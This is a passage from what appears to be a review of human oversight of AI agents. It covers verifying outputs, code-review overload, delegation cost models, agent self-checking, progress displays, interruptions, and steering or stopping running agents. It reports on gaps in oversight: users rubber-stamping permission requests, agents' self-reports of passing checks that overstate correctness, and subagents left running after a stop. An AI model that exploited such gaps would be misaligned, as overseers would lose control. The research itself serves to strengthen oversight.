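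The links saved people from scrolling through the trace to find the evidence, but they still had to judge whether it was good enough. They tended to check things with clear answers, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and miss errors elsewhere. In the study of the three shorter displays, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. This overlaps with automation bias, although these participants did look at information besides the answer, which the agent had selected for them.

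Participants also had trouble seeing what the agent had left out. They wondered whether it had skipped better sources, and one pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have evened out the results for the two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life. If so, people at work probably miss more than 11 of every 24 wrong answers, and a display that makes quick checks easier might matter more there than in the study.

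### When there is more to check

People in these studies judged one answer at a time, but at work the amount of output can grow much faster than the number of people available to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers submitted code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. As the AI-written share rose to about 90 per cent, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

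Reviewers didn't speed up to match. AI-written requests waited longer for review than other requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. They also received more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, and late in the study it started using AI review and automatic approval.

The quality measures show no sign of a disaster. The share of requests that went into the product stayed about the same, although laxer review could also explain that. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, are better evidence. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while total requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became rarer relative to requests. But reverts don't capture mistakes that nobody has found yet.

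Records from public projects also suggest that a lot of AI-written code gets little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though people can look at code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research and development projects, someone other than the pull request's author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

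Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this pressure won't go away as models improve. In Liang's model, a person has to inspect at least some fraction of the output, so twice as much output takes twice as long to check. A more trustworthy agent lowers the fraction, but checking time still grows in proportion to output unless tests or formal proofs can do the checking. Liang openly assumes this proportionality, but the model is still useful for showing that an agent that does ten times as much work has to be about ten times as trustworthy to keep the person's checking time the same.

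### When it pays to delegate and when it pays to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a rational worker would do. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and accept the result, or give it to the system and check. If the check reveals an error, the worker does the whole task again. The model needs seven quantities, which appear here with simplified symbols and invented values for an illustration:

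| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Cost of doing the task by hand | 60 minutes |
| *D* | Cost of delegating it | 5 minutes |
| *K* | Cost of checking the result | 20 minutes, later 50 |
| *h* | Chance that the worker gets it right by hand | 100% |
| *a* | Chance that the AI system gets it right | 90% |
| *c* | Share of the AI system's errors that checking catches | 60% |
| *S* | How much better success is than failure | 600 minutes |

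Delegating without checking beats working by hand when the time saved is worth more than the extra failures:

*H* − *D* > *S*(*h* − *a*).

Once the worker has delegated, checking pays when

(1 − *a*) × *c* × (*Sh* − *H*) > *K*.

The left side is the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times what the worker gains by redoing the task. In the full model, the worker also chooses how hard to check. Checking harder costs more and catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last.

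In the illustration, the AI system gets one task in ten wrong, and an error that nobody catches costs ten hours of work to put right. Checking catches 6 per cent of tasks as faulty and misses another 4 per cent. The expected costs, in minutes, are:

| Choice | Delegating, checking and redoing, or working by hand | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Delegate without checking | 5 | 60 | 65 |
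| Delegate, with a 20-minute check | 28.6 | 24 | 52.6 |
| Delegate, with a 50-minute check | 58.6 | 24 | 82.6 |

With a 20-minute check, the worker should delegate the task and check the output. If the check takes 50 minutes, the worker should do the task by hand, because delegating would take 58.6 minutes, only slightly less than the 60 by hand, and missed errors would add another 24.

This result depends on the worker never making a mistake. If the worker gets 2 per cent of tasks wrong by hand, working by hand comes to 72 minutes, delegating with a 50-minute check to about 83, and delegating without any check to 65, the lowest of the three. So a rational person who finds checking too time-consuming may stop checking instead of taking the work back.

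Huang and colleagues find abrupt switches like this throughout their model. A worker who is only slightly worse at checking than a colleague may not check at all. A better AI system can also lead workers to stop checking, because there are fewer errors to find and checking is less likely to be worth the effort. This choice makes sense given what the worker stands to lose, but it lowers the quality of the work and can hurt an employer who loses more from a failure than the worker does.

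The researchers also fitted the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases alone and with AI help. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 per cent of cases. The AI system alone did so in 37 per cent, and the clinician with AI help did so in 39 per cent, in about a third less time than without it. In the fitted model, checking took 62 per cent as long as working by hand and caught only 9 per cent of the system's errors. The 9 per cent figure rests on a single extra correct case, so it demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

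The standard version of the model assumes that the worker knows how good the AI system is and how many of its errors a check would catch. Huang and colleagues relax the first assumption and find that workers who overrate the system delegate even more. People are probably no better at estimating their own catch rate. Panko found that people are aware of few of their own errors, and Grunde-McLaughlin's new display seems to have made people overestimate how well they were checking. It lowered *K* and left *c* unchanged, but people became more confident.

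Workers can often keep the good parts of a task and fix the rest instead of redoing it all. Huang and colleagues tested this by reducing the effort of redoing a task to 80 per cent of the full amount, and the worker's best choices hardly changed. Even a much bigger reduction makes little difference in the illustration. If a caught error takes 6 minutes to fix instead of 60, the worker saves 54 minutes, but only on the 6 per cent of tasks where the check catches an error. The average saving is about 3 minutes per task, so the 50-minute check still takes far too long to be worthwhile. If the AI system got 40 per cent of tasks wrong, the average saving would be 13 minutes. Easy correction therefore helps most when errors are common and easy to find. This also limits Horvitz's argument that software should do more unasked when its mistakes are easy to correct, because people can correct only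 the mistakes they notice.

### Displays that make checking cheaper or better

A display can shorten the check or help people catch more errors. In the illustration, halving the 20-minute check saves 10 minutes per task, and raising the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent saves about 11 minutes.

A list of the agent's assumptions can do both. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay less. Only two of the twelve participants noticed this in the ordinary trace, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. In a list, "assumed: not a Washington resident" takes a second to read, and the person checking already knows whether it's true. Participants in the later studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. They also worried that a short list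 might be incomplete, and it would indeed leave out an error like a misread date, which the agent wouldn't regard as an assumption.

Putting sources beside claims makes it quicker to check individual facts. In the comparison of the three shorter displays, people spent the least time on wrong answers with the citation display, an average of 294 seconds, but still misjudged nearly half of those answers. One participant complained that citations push people to follow the same path as the agent, when other sources might disagree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also object in *Position* that citations let people verify what a source says but not how the AI system reasoned from it, so a report can cite accurate sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

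Displays can also separate what the agent found to be false from what it couldn't find, which helps people notice omissions. For example, if the agent reports that it found no youth price and used an estimate, the person knows what to look up. One participant preferred the specification display because it made this distinction, while the other two displays made the result look more certain than it was.

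Showing the differences from the previous version should save a checker the most work when they have already checked an earlier version, because they only need to read the changes. Programmers routinely review code this way. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's opening study asked for something similar when the agent revised its plan, but the researchers didn't test it. A display of differences doesn't flag things that should have changed but didn't. If an organiser changes the date of a dinner, the new draft may keep a guest list based on who was free on the old date. The display would highlight the date and leave the guest list unmarked.

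General warnings seem to do little to reduce the effort of checking or improve its accuracy. Respondents in a study by Kelley and colleagues disliked being told that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred being told to double-check the results, and some asked how to do it quickly.

### Letting the AI system check its own work

AI systems could perhaps check their own work so that people don't have to, and agents already try to do this. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each model attempted each of 89 tasks three times. The researchers used other language models to find the moment when an agent first had a complete solution, then replayed the run up to that point and applied the official test. This let them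 compare the results of the agent's own checks with whether the solution was correct.

The agents checked their solutions over 99 per cent of the time, though their basic instructions didn't tell them to. On average, the checks exposed 61 per cent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49 per cent of those. This raised the average success rate from 32 per cent for the first complete solution to 57 per cent at the end of the run. In the delegation model, self-checking raises *a*, the chance that the person receives correct work.

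An agent's check is much more reliable when it finds an error than when it finds none. When the check found an error, there was one 93 per cent of the time. When it found none, the solution was correct only 52 per cent of the time. At least on tasks this hard, "all checks passed" in an agent's summary is weaker evidence of a correct solution than it seems.

In these results, finding errors was harder than fixing them for the stronger models, but not for the weaker ones. The four models with the highest final scores, which include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, caught 49 to 58 per cent of their wrong solutions and repaired 68 to 76 per cent of the ones they caught. The other six caught 63 to 72 per cent but repaired only 24 to 55 per cent of those. The stronger models probably caught a smaller share because they make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones left are harder to see. Panko's students were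 in a similar position when they rechecked spreadsheets from which they had already removed the easy errors. Newer models have since replaced these models, and the pattern may not hold for them.

Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues let a weaker model finish its first complete solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. Training the weaker model on the stronger model's continuations raised success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points for three models.

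Terminal tasks are well suited to self-checking because the computer supplies outside evidence. In one run, an agent wrote a mathematical proof, tried to compile it, got an error message pointing to a line, and fixed that line. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without such feedback often made it worse. An agent arranging a dinner has no equivalent test for whether the team will like the restaurant. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its checks may rest on the same misunderstanding.

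A separate AI reviewer might avoid that last problem, but people then have to check its comments too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers who use AI in code review, 89 per cent of respondents checked whether AI comments on the code were valid. That can be fairly quick, because a comment about a fault usually points to a particular place. One developer would go to the line attached to a comment and decide whether the comment was right. If the AI reviewer finds no faults, the developer has to read the whole change to find out whether the reviewer missed any.

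## Showing running work so that people notice in time

While an agent is working, the person who could correct it is often doing something else. They have no finished answer to check yet and don't know when anything worth seeing will appear. To step in early enough, they have to look at the right moment or have their attention drawn to the work, and what they see has to conflict with something they know or want.

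People interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a Claude model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32 per cent, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 per cent the person was changing the requirements. People who change the requirements already know why they are interrupting, but they still need to see how far the agent has got.

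### Four kinds of display

A live trace shows each step as it happens. A progress summary condenses the steps into a line or two, such as "checked nine calendars, now looking for a table on the 12th". A list of decisions shows the choices the agent made because the request left them open. An alert appears only when something specific happens, such as a failed payment.

| Display | Cost in attention | Errors it tends to reveal | Errors it tends to hide |
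|---|---|---|---|
| Live trace | Steady reading for as long as the run lasts | Wrong files or sources, loops, failed steps | Anything buried among routine steps |
| Progress summary | An occasional glance | A stalled run, a wrong overall direction | Wrong details, steps the agent skipped |
| List of decisions | A short read, and some thought about each item | Gaps in the request that the agent filled badly | Instructions the agent misread |
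| Alert | Nothing until it arrives, then an interruption | Problems that someone thought to define in advance | Everything else |

This comparison is partly inference, since researchers have mostly studied these displays one at a time. In the example of the dinner with the wrong date, the trace would contain "12th" in every calendar search, among dozens of other details. A decision list would leave the date out, and no alert would go off, because nothing failed. The progress summary would probably work best, as long as it repeated the date. If the agent had instead assumed a 7 pm start, the decision list would be the best place for the organiser to notice it.

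A complete list of an agent's decisions could be very long and tedious to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made each one. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. It is more promising to start by showing people the roughly 30 per cent of planning decisions that the agent made.

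### Sidecar

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied what people do during waits of up to several minutes. They first interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company about their most recent waits. The users couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Ten of the 12 people often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. One person regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones or social media, which could hold their attention for longer than they intended.

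The team then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. A separate, faster model reads the conversation, the trace and whatever the agent has produced so far. Below the chat, Sidecar lists decisions that the person's request didn't specify, along with ideas to explore. For example, if the agent is building an app for planning a shared meal, the list might include the app's formula for the number of dishes, and clicking that item shows the code. People can also ask Sidecar questions and use it to draft their next message to the agent. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and a draft reaches the agent only if the person sends it.

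People found an early version too distracting because whole cards appeared during waits and then vanished. The final version keeps the panel in place and changes only the small text inside it. The team also tried to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

Sixteen people tested Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools, each working for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without. The researchers told them to spend the waits as they normally would. The 119 waits typically lasted a little over a minute. The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

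| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention drifted away from the task | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered new alternatives | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 |
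| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5 | 6 |

Sidecar clearly kept people more focused on the task, although the tab figures don't capture some distractions, such as one participant using a phone while on the agent's tab. The differences in the last two ratings, which matter most for noticing errors, were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27 and 0.24). The differences in the other ratings were significant after a correction for testing many items.

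The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants described discovering an unwanted decision during a run. One who was building a game said that with Sidecar they could see what kind of game the agent was making in time to intervene, but without it they found out only when the finished interface appeared. However, Pu and colleagues didn't plant errors or measure how soon people noticed them, so the study can't show whether Sidecar improved detection. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

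Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. They were relying on a second model to pick out what mattered, and may have become less likely to notice anything it left out.

The extra mental demand came partly from thinking harder about the task, which people welcomed, and partly from working out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next appeared, and described being caught in a loop of thinking ahead. A designer with no coding background didn't care how the app's algorithm worked but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font. A decision list is probably most useful when it covers the kinds of decision the reader wants to make.

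The experiment compared having all of Sidecar with having none of it, so the chat may have mattered more than the lists. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and that interest might fade with daily use.

### Returning to a task after doing something else

Sidecar gives people a reason to stay with the agent, whereas *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that run for minutes or hours while the person can spare only a few seconds at a time. Its goal is to let the person come back and understand the task without rereading a conversation.

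They describe three things a returning person might do. "Delegate" means setting or revising the goal in words, "Adjust" means using a control such as a pause button, and "Check" means reading the current state. All three use the same stored description of the task,

*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩,

where *G* is the goal, *C* the constraints, *S* the state that the system can observe, *A* the available actions and *H* the history. For the dinner, *G* would be a meal for nine and *C* would include the date. *S* might be "six of nine calendars checked". If the organiser changes the date, the system updates *C* and works out what to do next, but the pause button stays where it was.

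In the prototype, Orvlet, each task appears at the edge of the screen as a small pill-shaped label with its status and main control. After three seconds without use, the label becomes partly transparent, unless something needs attention. Pointing at it or opening it brings up a card with more detail. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge of the screen and stays there until the person reads or dismisses it. The question doesn't move the cursor away from what the person is typing.

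Jin and colleagues did not test Orvlet with users, but they illustrate it with four uses: playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, counting a software project's stars on GitHub, and comparing two share prices. In each case, the state fits on a small card and mistakes do little harm. Forty minutes of research would be much harder to summarise in the same space, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compact display can hide rare but necessary decisions. Calm Agent is a reasonable proposal for helping people return to a task, but there is no evidence yet that it helps them notice errors.

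### What it costs to interrupt someone

An agent that sends an alert or asks a question interrupts the person's other work. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the points many people agreed on, such as just after someone finishes an edit, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while someone is typing.

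Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. In some trials, a news item filled the screen at a good, bad or random moment, and the student had to choose a headline for it. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at bad moments than at good ones, and frustration was 49 per cent higher. Students rated the software as 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments.

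Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The software recorded times only to the nearest second, so it could have missed short delays. The study is better evidence about irritation than about lost work, but irritation matters if it leads people to turn alerts off.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain why resuming work can be difficult. In their model, people act on whichever goal is most active in memory. A goal becomes more active each time a person brings it to mind and fades with age. In simplified form, its activation is

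*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is the time since it was formed. A goal that is four times as old needs twice as many reminders to be equally active. Once people put a goal aside, it also competes with newer goals, so they need a cue to bring it back. The cue has to be present when they leave the task, so that they can associate it with the goal, and again when they return.

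Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people repeatedly set one goal aside to pursue another. They suggested that the moment between an alert and the interruption gives people a chance to prepare. Later experiments with a similar puzzle support this. In *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption*, people resumed faster if they'd had a moment to prepare, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed while they were away. *Interruption of the tower of London task* reports that people took longer to retrieve the goal after longer and more complex interruptions.

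Even an interruption of a few seconds can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, gave people a task that required them to keep their place in a sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in the sequence, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. A question from an agent may therefore harm a person's work much more than the time lost in answering it does.

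These tasks were much simpler than office work, but the results suggest two things designers could try. An agent could show a small sign that it has a question and let the person finish a sentence before opening it. When people return to a running task, they should find their original request and the main controls where they left them. Orvlet's stable controls fit the second suggestion.

### When an agent should ask

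Whether an agent should ask a question or continue on an assumption depends on the cost of interrupting the person and the cost of being wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the assumption is wrong, *R* the cost of putting it right later, and *I* the cost of interrupting the person, including the time they need to get back to their own work. If the person won't see the assumption until it is too late, asking is better when

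*qR* > *I*.

Suppose the organiser didn't give a start time and the agent assumes 7 pm. This assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and fixing it after the invitations have gone out would take 30 minutes. Continuing without asking would therefore lose 6 minutes on average. If a question would take up 3 minutes of the organiser's time, the agent should ask.

The agent could also continue but show its assumption in a decision list. Let *d* be the chance that the organiser notices a wrong assumption in time and *r* the cost of fixing it then. The expected cost becomes

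*q*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*R*].

If an early fix takes 4 minutes and the organiser has a 75 per cent chance of noticing in time, the expected time lost is 2.1 minutes, not counting the time it takes to read the list. Showing the assumption is then slightly better than asking. If the organiser is busy and has only a 25 per cent chance of noticing, the expected loss rises to 4.7 minutes and the agent should ask. So an agent should ask more questions when nobody is watching its display, even though that is often when people least want to be interrupted.

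The best time to ask depends on when a mistake would become much more serious. The agent might ask about the start time just before it books a table. Until then, it can gather dietary requirements and wait for a good moment. It can also save up several questions so that it interrupts the organiser only once. But Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that a question about something as central as the date shouldn't wait.

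Jin and colleagues give similar advice without the arithmetic. They suggest that an agent keep non-urgent questions available without interrupting the person, and use stronger signals for urgent ones. They also point out that an agent that asks about every ambiguity hands the work back to the person, and that grouping questions can delay an urgent one.

All of this works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which it won't if it has misread the date. Claude Code seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic found that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. The company cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of these stops),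 while 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

### How often people step in

The same research shows how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
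|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. It thinks people may also interrupt more often because they have a better sense of when to intervene.

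Anthropic's study of expertise gives this reading some support. Experts' prompts set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, so experts let the agent do more between prompts. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time and novices 4 per cent. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of troubled sessions, and everyone else on 5 to 7 per cent. However, the model that rated expertise took into account whether the person tended to correct Claude, which could in itself make experts look good at correcting it. The ratings also reflected knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool.

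The other explanation is that people pay less attention as they get used to the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent rejected a dangerous command that the researchers had inserted into an approval request. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

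The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the results suggest that beginners who approve every action may not be supervising very closely. If so, experienced users lose little oversight by switching to automatic approval.

Both readings could be right. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They may stop reading individual commands but still care about the overall direction, which would fit how people and the agent divide up decisions.

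The interruption rate can't show how well people supervise, because it doesn't show how many turns needed an interruption. Interrupting the right 9 per cent of turns would be excellent supervision if 10 per cent went wrong, but poor if 30 per cent did. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who disliked the tool probably left long before their 750th session. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better test would plant known errors in running tasks and measure how many of the errors people catch, and how soon.

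The pattern may also differ outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. It says the shift away from approving each step may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Automatic approval has since become a weaker sign of trust, because many people now use it without having chosen it. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of each action, rather than the user's approval of each step, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

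## Getting a message into a running task: steering, queueing and stopping

A user who notices a problem while an agent is working can usually type a message to it. The agent may read the message within seconds or only after it finishes the task, depending on the product, its settings and which key the user presses. Steering sends a message that the agent reads during its current task and is meant to act on at once. Queueing holds the message until the task is finished. Stopping ends the agent's current activity before it finishes.

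### Where a message goes while the agent is busy

Because the model works only from its context, the software has to hold a new message until it next calls the model. According to the *Steering queue* documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the software runs the whole batch of tool calls that the model has requested, then adds any waiting messages before calling the model again. This keeps each tool's result next to the request that produced it.

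With a queue and a stop control added, the loop looks roughly like this:

```
run_task(request):
    add request to context
    repeat:
        add waiting steering messages to context
        reply = model(context)
        add reply to context
        if reply contains no tool calls:
            move unread steering messages to front of queue
            return
        for each call in reply:
            add run_tool(call) to context

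when the person presses stop:
    cancel the model request or tool call in progress
    drop the calls that have not started
    add "interrupted by user" and partial results to context
    leave run_task

when no task is running:
    run_task(first message in queue)
```

The line about unread messages follows the design of GitHub's Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building applications on the company's coding agent. If a correction arrives while the model is writing its final answer, no later model call in that task can include it. The SDK then moves the correction to the front of the queue, where it starts the next task.

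Suppose the agent planning the team dinner asks for two tool calls in one reply, first to book a table on the 12th and then to email nine guests. The booking is in progress when the organiser realises the dinner is on the 19th.

| What the organiser does | Booking in progress | Email not yet started | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | Finishes | Goes out | Reads the new date before choosing its next step |
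| Queues | Finishes | Goes out | Completes the dinner for the 12th, then reads the new date |
| Stops | The software cancels it, perhaps too late | Never runs | Waits |
| Stops, then sends the new date | The software cancels it, perhaps too late | Never runs | Starts again from the new date, with its earlier work still in the context |

Steering can't prevent the email, even if the software hadn't started sending it when the organiser typed, because the software finishes the whole batch before it delivers the message. A developer could make the software check for messages after every call and skip the rest of the batch if one has arrived. The model would then need a note in place of each missing result, so that it doesn't assume the email went out. Even this fails if the calls run at the same time, because the email would already be on its way. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025)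 describes a framework for building agents that can run a batch in parallel.

The wait for a steered message depends mostly on the agent's longest steps. If the steps of a run take *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and the person types at a random moment, the average wait is

(*t*₁² + *t*₂² + …) / 2(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …).

Long steps affect the average wait most because people are more likely to send a message during one and then have longer to wait. In a run with nine 4-second steps and one 120-second step, the average step takes about 16 seconds, but a steering message waits 47 seconds on average. A queued message would wait 78 seconds on average, and a stop could take effect almost at once.

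### Steering or queueing by default

GitHub's SDK queues a message unless the developer selects "immediate" mode. GitHub recommends saving that mode for corrections and keeping them short, because queueing is more predictable and several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. For a large change of direction, it suggests stopping the agent and starting over. GitHub gives no measurements to support this advice. The command-line version of Copilot instead treats everything a person types during a task as steering and has no separate queue.

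Several other companies have also made steering the default. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announces the change for one coding agent because steering gets the agent to act on feedback sooner and waste less time on unnecessary checks. Actions such as shipping code are still queued, since people usually want the agent to finish first. Replit's app-building agent also steers by default, but people can change the setting or reverse it for one message with a keyboard shortcut. Queued messages appear in a drawer above the chat box, where people can edit, reorder or delete them, or press "Steer now" to move an urgent one into the current task.

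OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* lists Enter as the key for steering and Tab as the key for queueing. Claude Code is more confusing because Anthropic's *Interactive mode* uses "queue" for both. It describes a typed correction as queued, even though the model reads it within the same task, which is steering. Shell commands and most of Claude Code's built-in commands do wait until the agent has finished.

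| Product | Ordinary message typed during a task | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot SDK | Queues | The developer can send it as steering |
| Copilot command line | Steers | No separate queue |
| Amp | Steers | People can still queue |
| Replit | Steers | Queue by setting or shortcut, then "Steer now" if needed |
| Codex command line | Steers with Enter | Tab queues |
| Claude Code | Steers once running tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter delivers it sooner |
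| OpenClaw | Steers | Queue messages singly, merge them into one, or abandon the task for the newest message |

Horvitz's reasoning about when software should act unasked can help with the choice of default. Let *p* be the share of messages that are corrections, *W* the cost of queueing a correction, and *F* the cost of steering with a message that could have waited. Steering is the better default when

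*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

If a queued correction wastes ten minutes and an unnecessary interruption wastes two, steering is better once more than one message in six is a correction. When people interrupt Claude Code, the reasons they give it suggest that corrections are common enough to justify steering, at least for coding, although interruptions aren't the same as typed messages. The case for steering is stronger for an agent that sends emails or spends money, since *W* then includes actions that are hard to reverse.

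Claude Code's Ctrl+Enter shortcut avoids the long waits. If the agent is running a shell command or another job that can continue in the background, the software moves it there and the model reads the message immediately. If the agent is only writing, or the job can't be moved, the software interrupts the writing or the job. This works well when a person wants to change the next step while a 20-minute test finishes. It is the wrong choice when the running command is the mistake, because the command keeps running in the background.

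### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent partway through a tool call can leave it unclear whether the call took effect. If the software cancels a booking request after it has reached the restaurant's server, the restaurant may still hold the table, but the agent never receives the confirmation. An agent that treats "cancelled" as "not done" might then book a second table. After a stop, the interface should list which calls finished, which never started and which have an unknown result. An agent that resumes should check the unknown ones before trying them again.

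AgentScope gives the model some of this information. When a person interrupts, the framework cancels the running operation but can keep a half-written reply or partial tool result in the agent's memory, along with a note that the user interrupted. If a tool was returning results bit by bit, the framework keeps those that had arrived and adds a notice such as "tool execution was interrupted". Gao and colleagues want this record to help the agent decide whether to resume, revise its work or do something else. Developers can also choose the agent's immediate response, such as a fixed message or a new one from the model.

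This should work well for searches. If an agent has checked six of nine calendars when the organiser interrupts, it can keep the six results, although they become useless if the date changes. With a booking, the agent can see from the notice that something is unfinished, but not whether the restaurant received the request.

Stopping the main agent may also leave other work running. Agents can start background commands and subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts. An older version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists one shortcut for interrupting Claude and another, pressed twice within three seconds, for ending all background subagents. The double press protects long jobs from an accidental keypress, but someone who uses only the interrupt shortcut may wrongly believe that everything has stopped. The interface needs to show what is still running and offer a way to stop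 all of it.

Queued messages can restart an agent after someone interrupts it. When someone presses Escape in Claude Code, the software interrupts the current work and sends whatever is in the queue. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes the same combination in another coding agent as "stop that and do this instead". This redirects the agent quickly, but it could surprise someone who wants the agent to stop completely and has forgotten a queued message. A stop button should make clear whether the agent will wait or go on to the next message.

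### How messages go astray

People can't tell whether they have time to steer unless the interface shows which actions are running and which the agent has already requested. If "email nine guests" is among them, they know to press stop. When a correction arrives too late, the interface should show what the agent did between the person pressing Enter and the model reading the message. With a label such as "read at 18:04, after the invitations went out", the organiser would know there is something to repair.

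Sometimes the task ends just before the correction arrives. Codex once used the same request to steer a running task and to start a new one. *feat(app-server): turn/steer API (#10821)*, a description of a later change to the software, explains that an application could try to correct a task that had already ended and accidentally start a new one. Codex now has a separate steering request that must identify the running task, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* specifies that the request fails if no task is running. The application can then keep the person's text in the box and show that the agent has finished. GitHub instead moves the message to the queue, which saves the person from sending it again, but the interface should show that the correction has become a new task.

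The opposite mistake is to treat a passing remark as an instruction. If an organiser types "we should do a summer party too", an agent that steers by default may drop the dinner and start planning the party. In OpenClaw's interrupt mode, even "thanks" would end the current task and start a new one. Amp suggests writing "When done, then ..." for something that can wait. Claude Code has a /btw command for side questions. The model answers from its existing context, without using tools, and the exchange never enters the main conversation. Before the person presses Enter, the interface should show whether the message will change the current task, be queued or only get an answer. Afterwards, the original task should still be visible, marked as running or abandoned.

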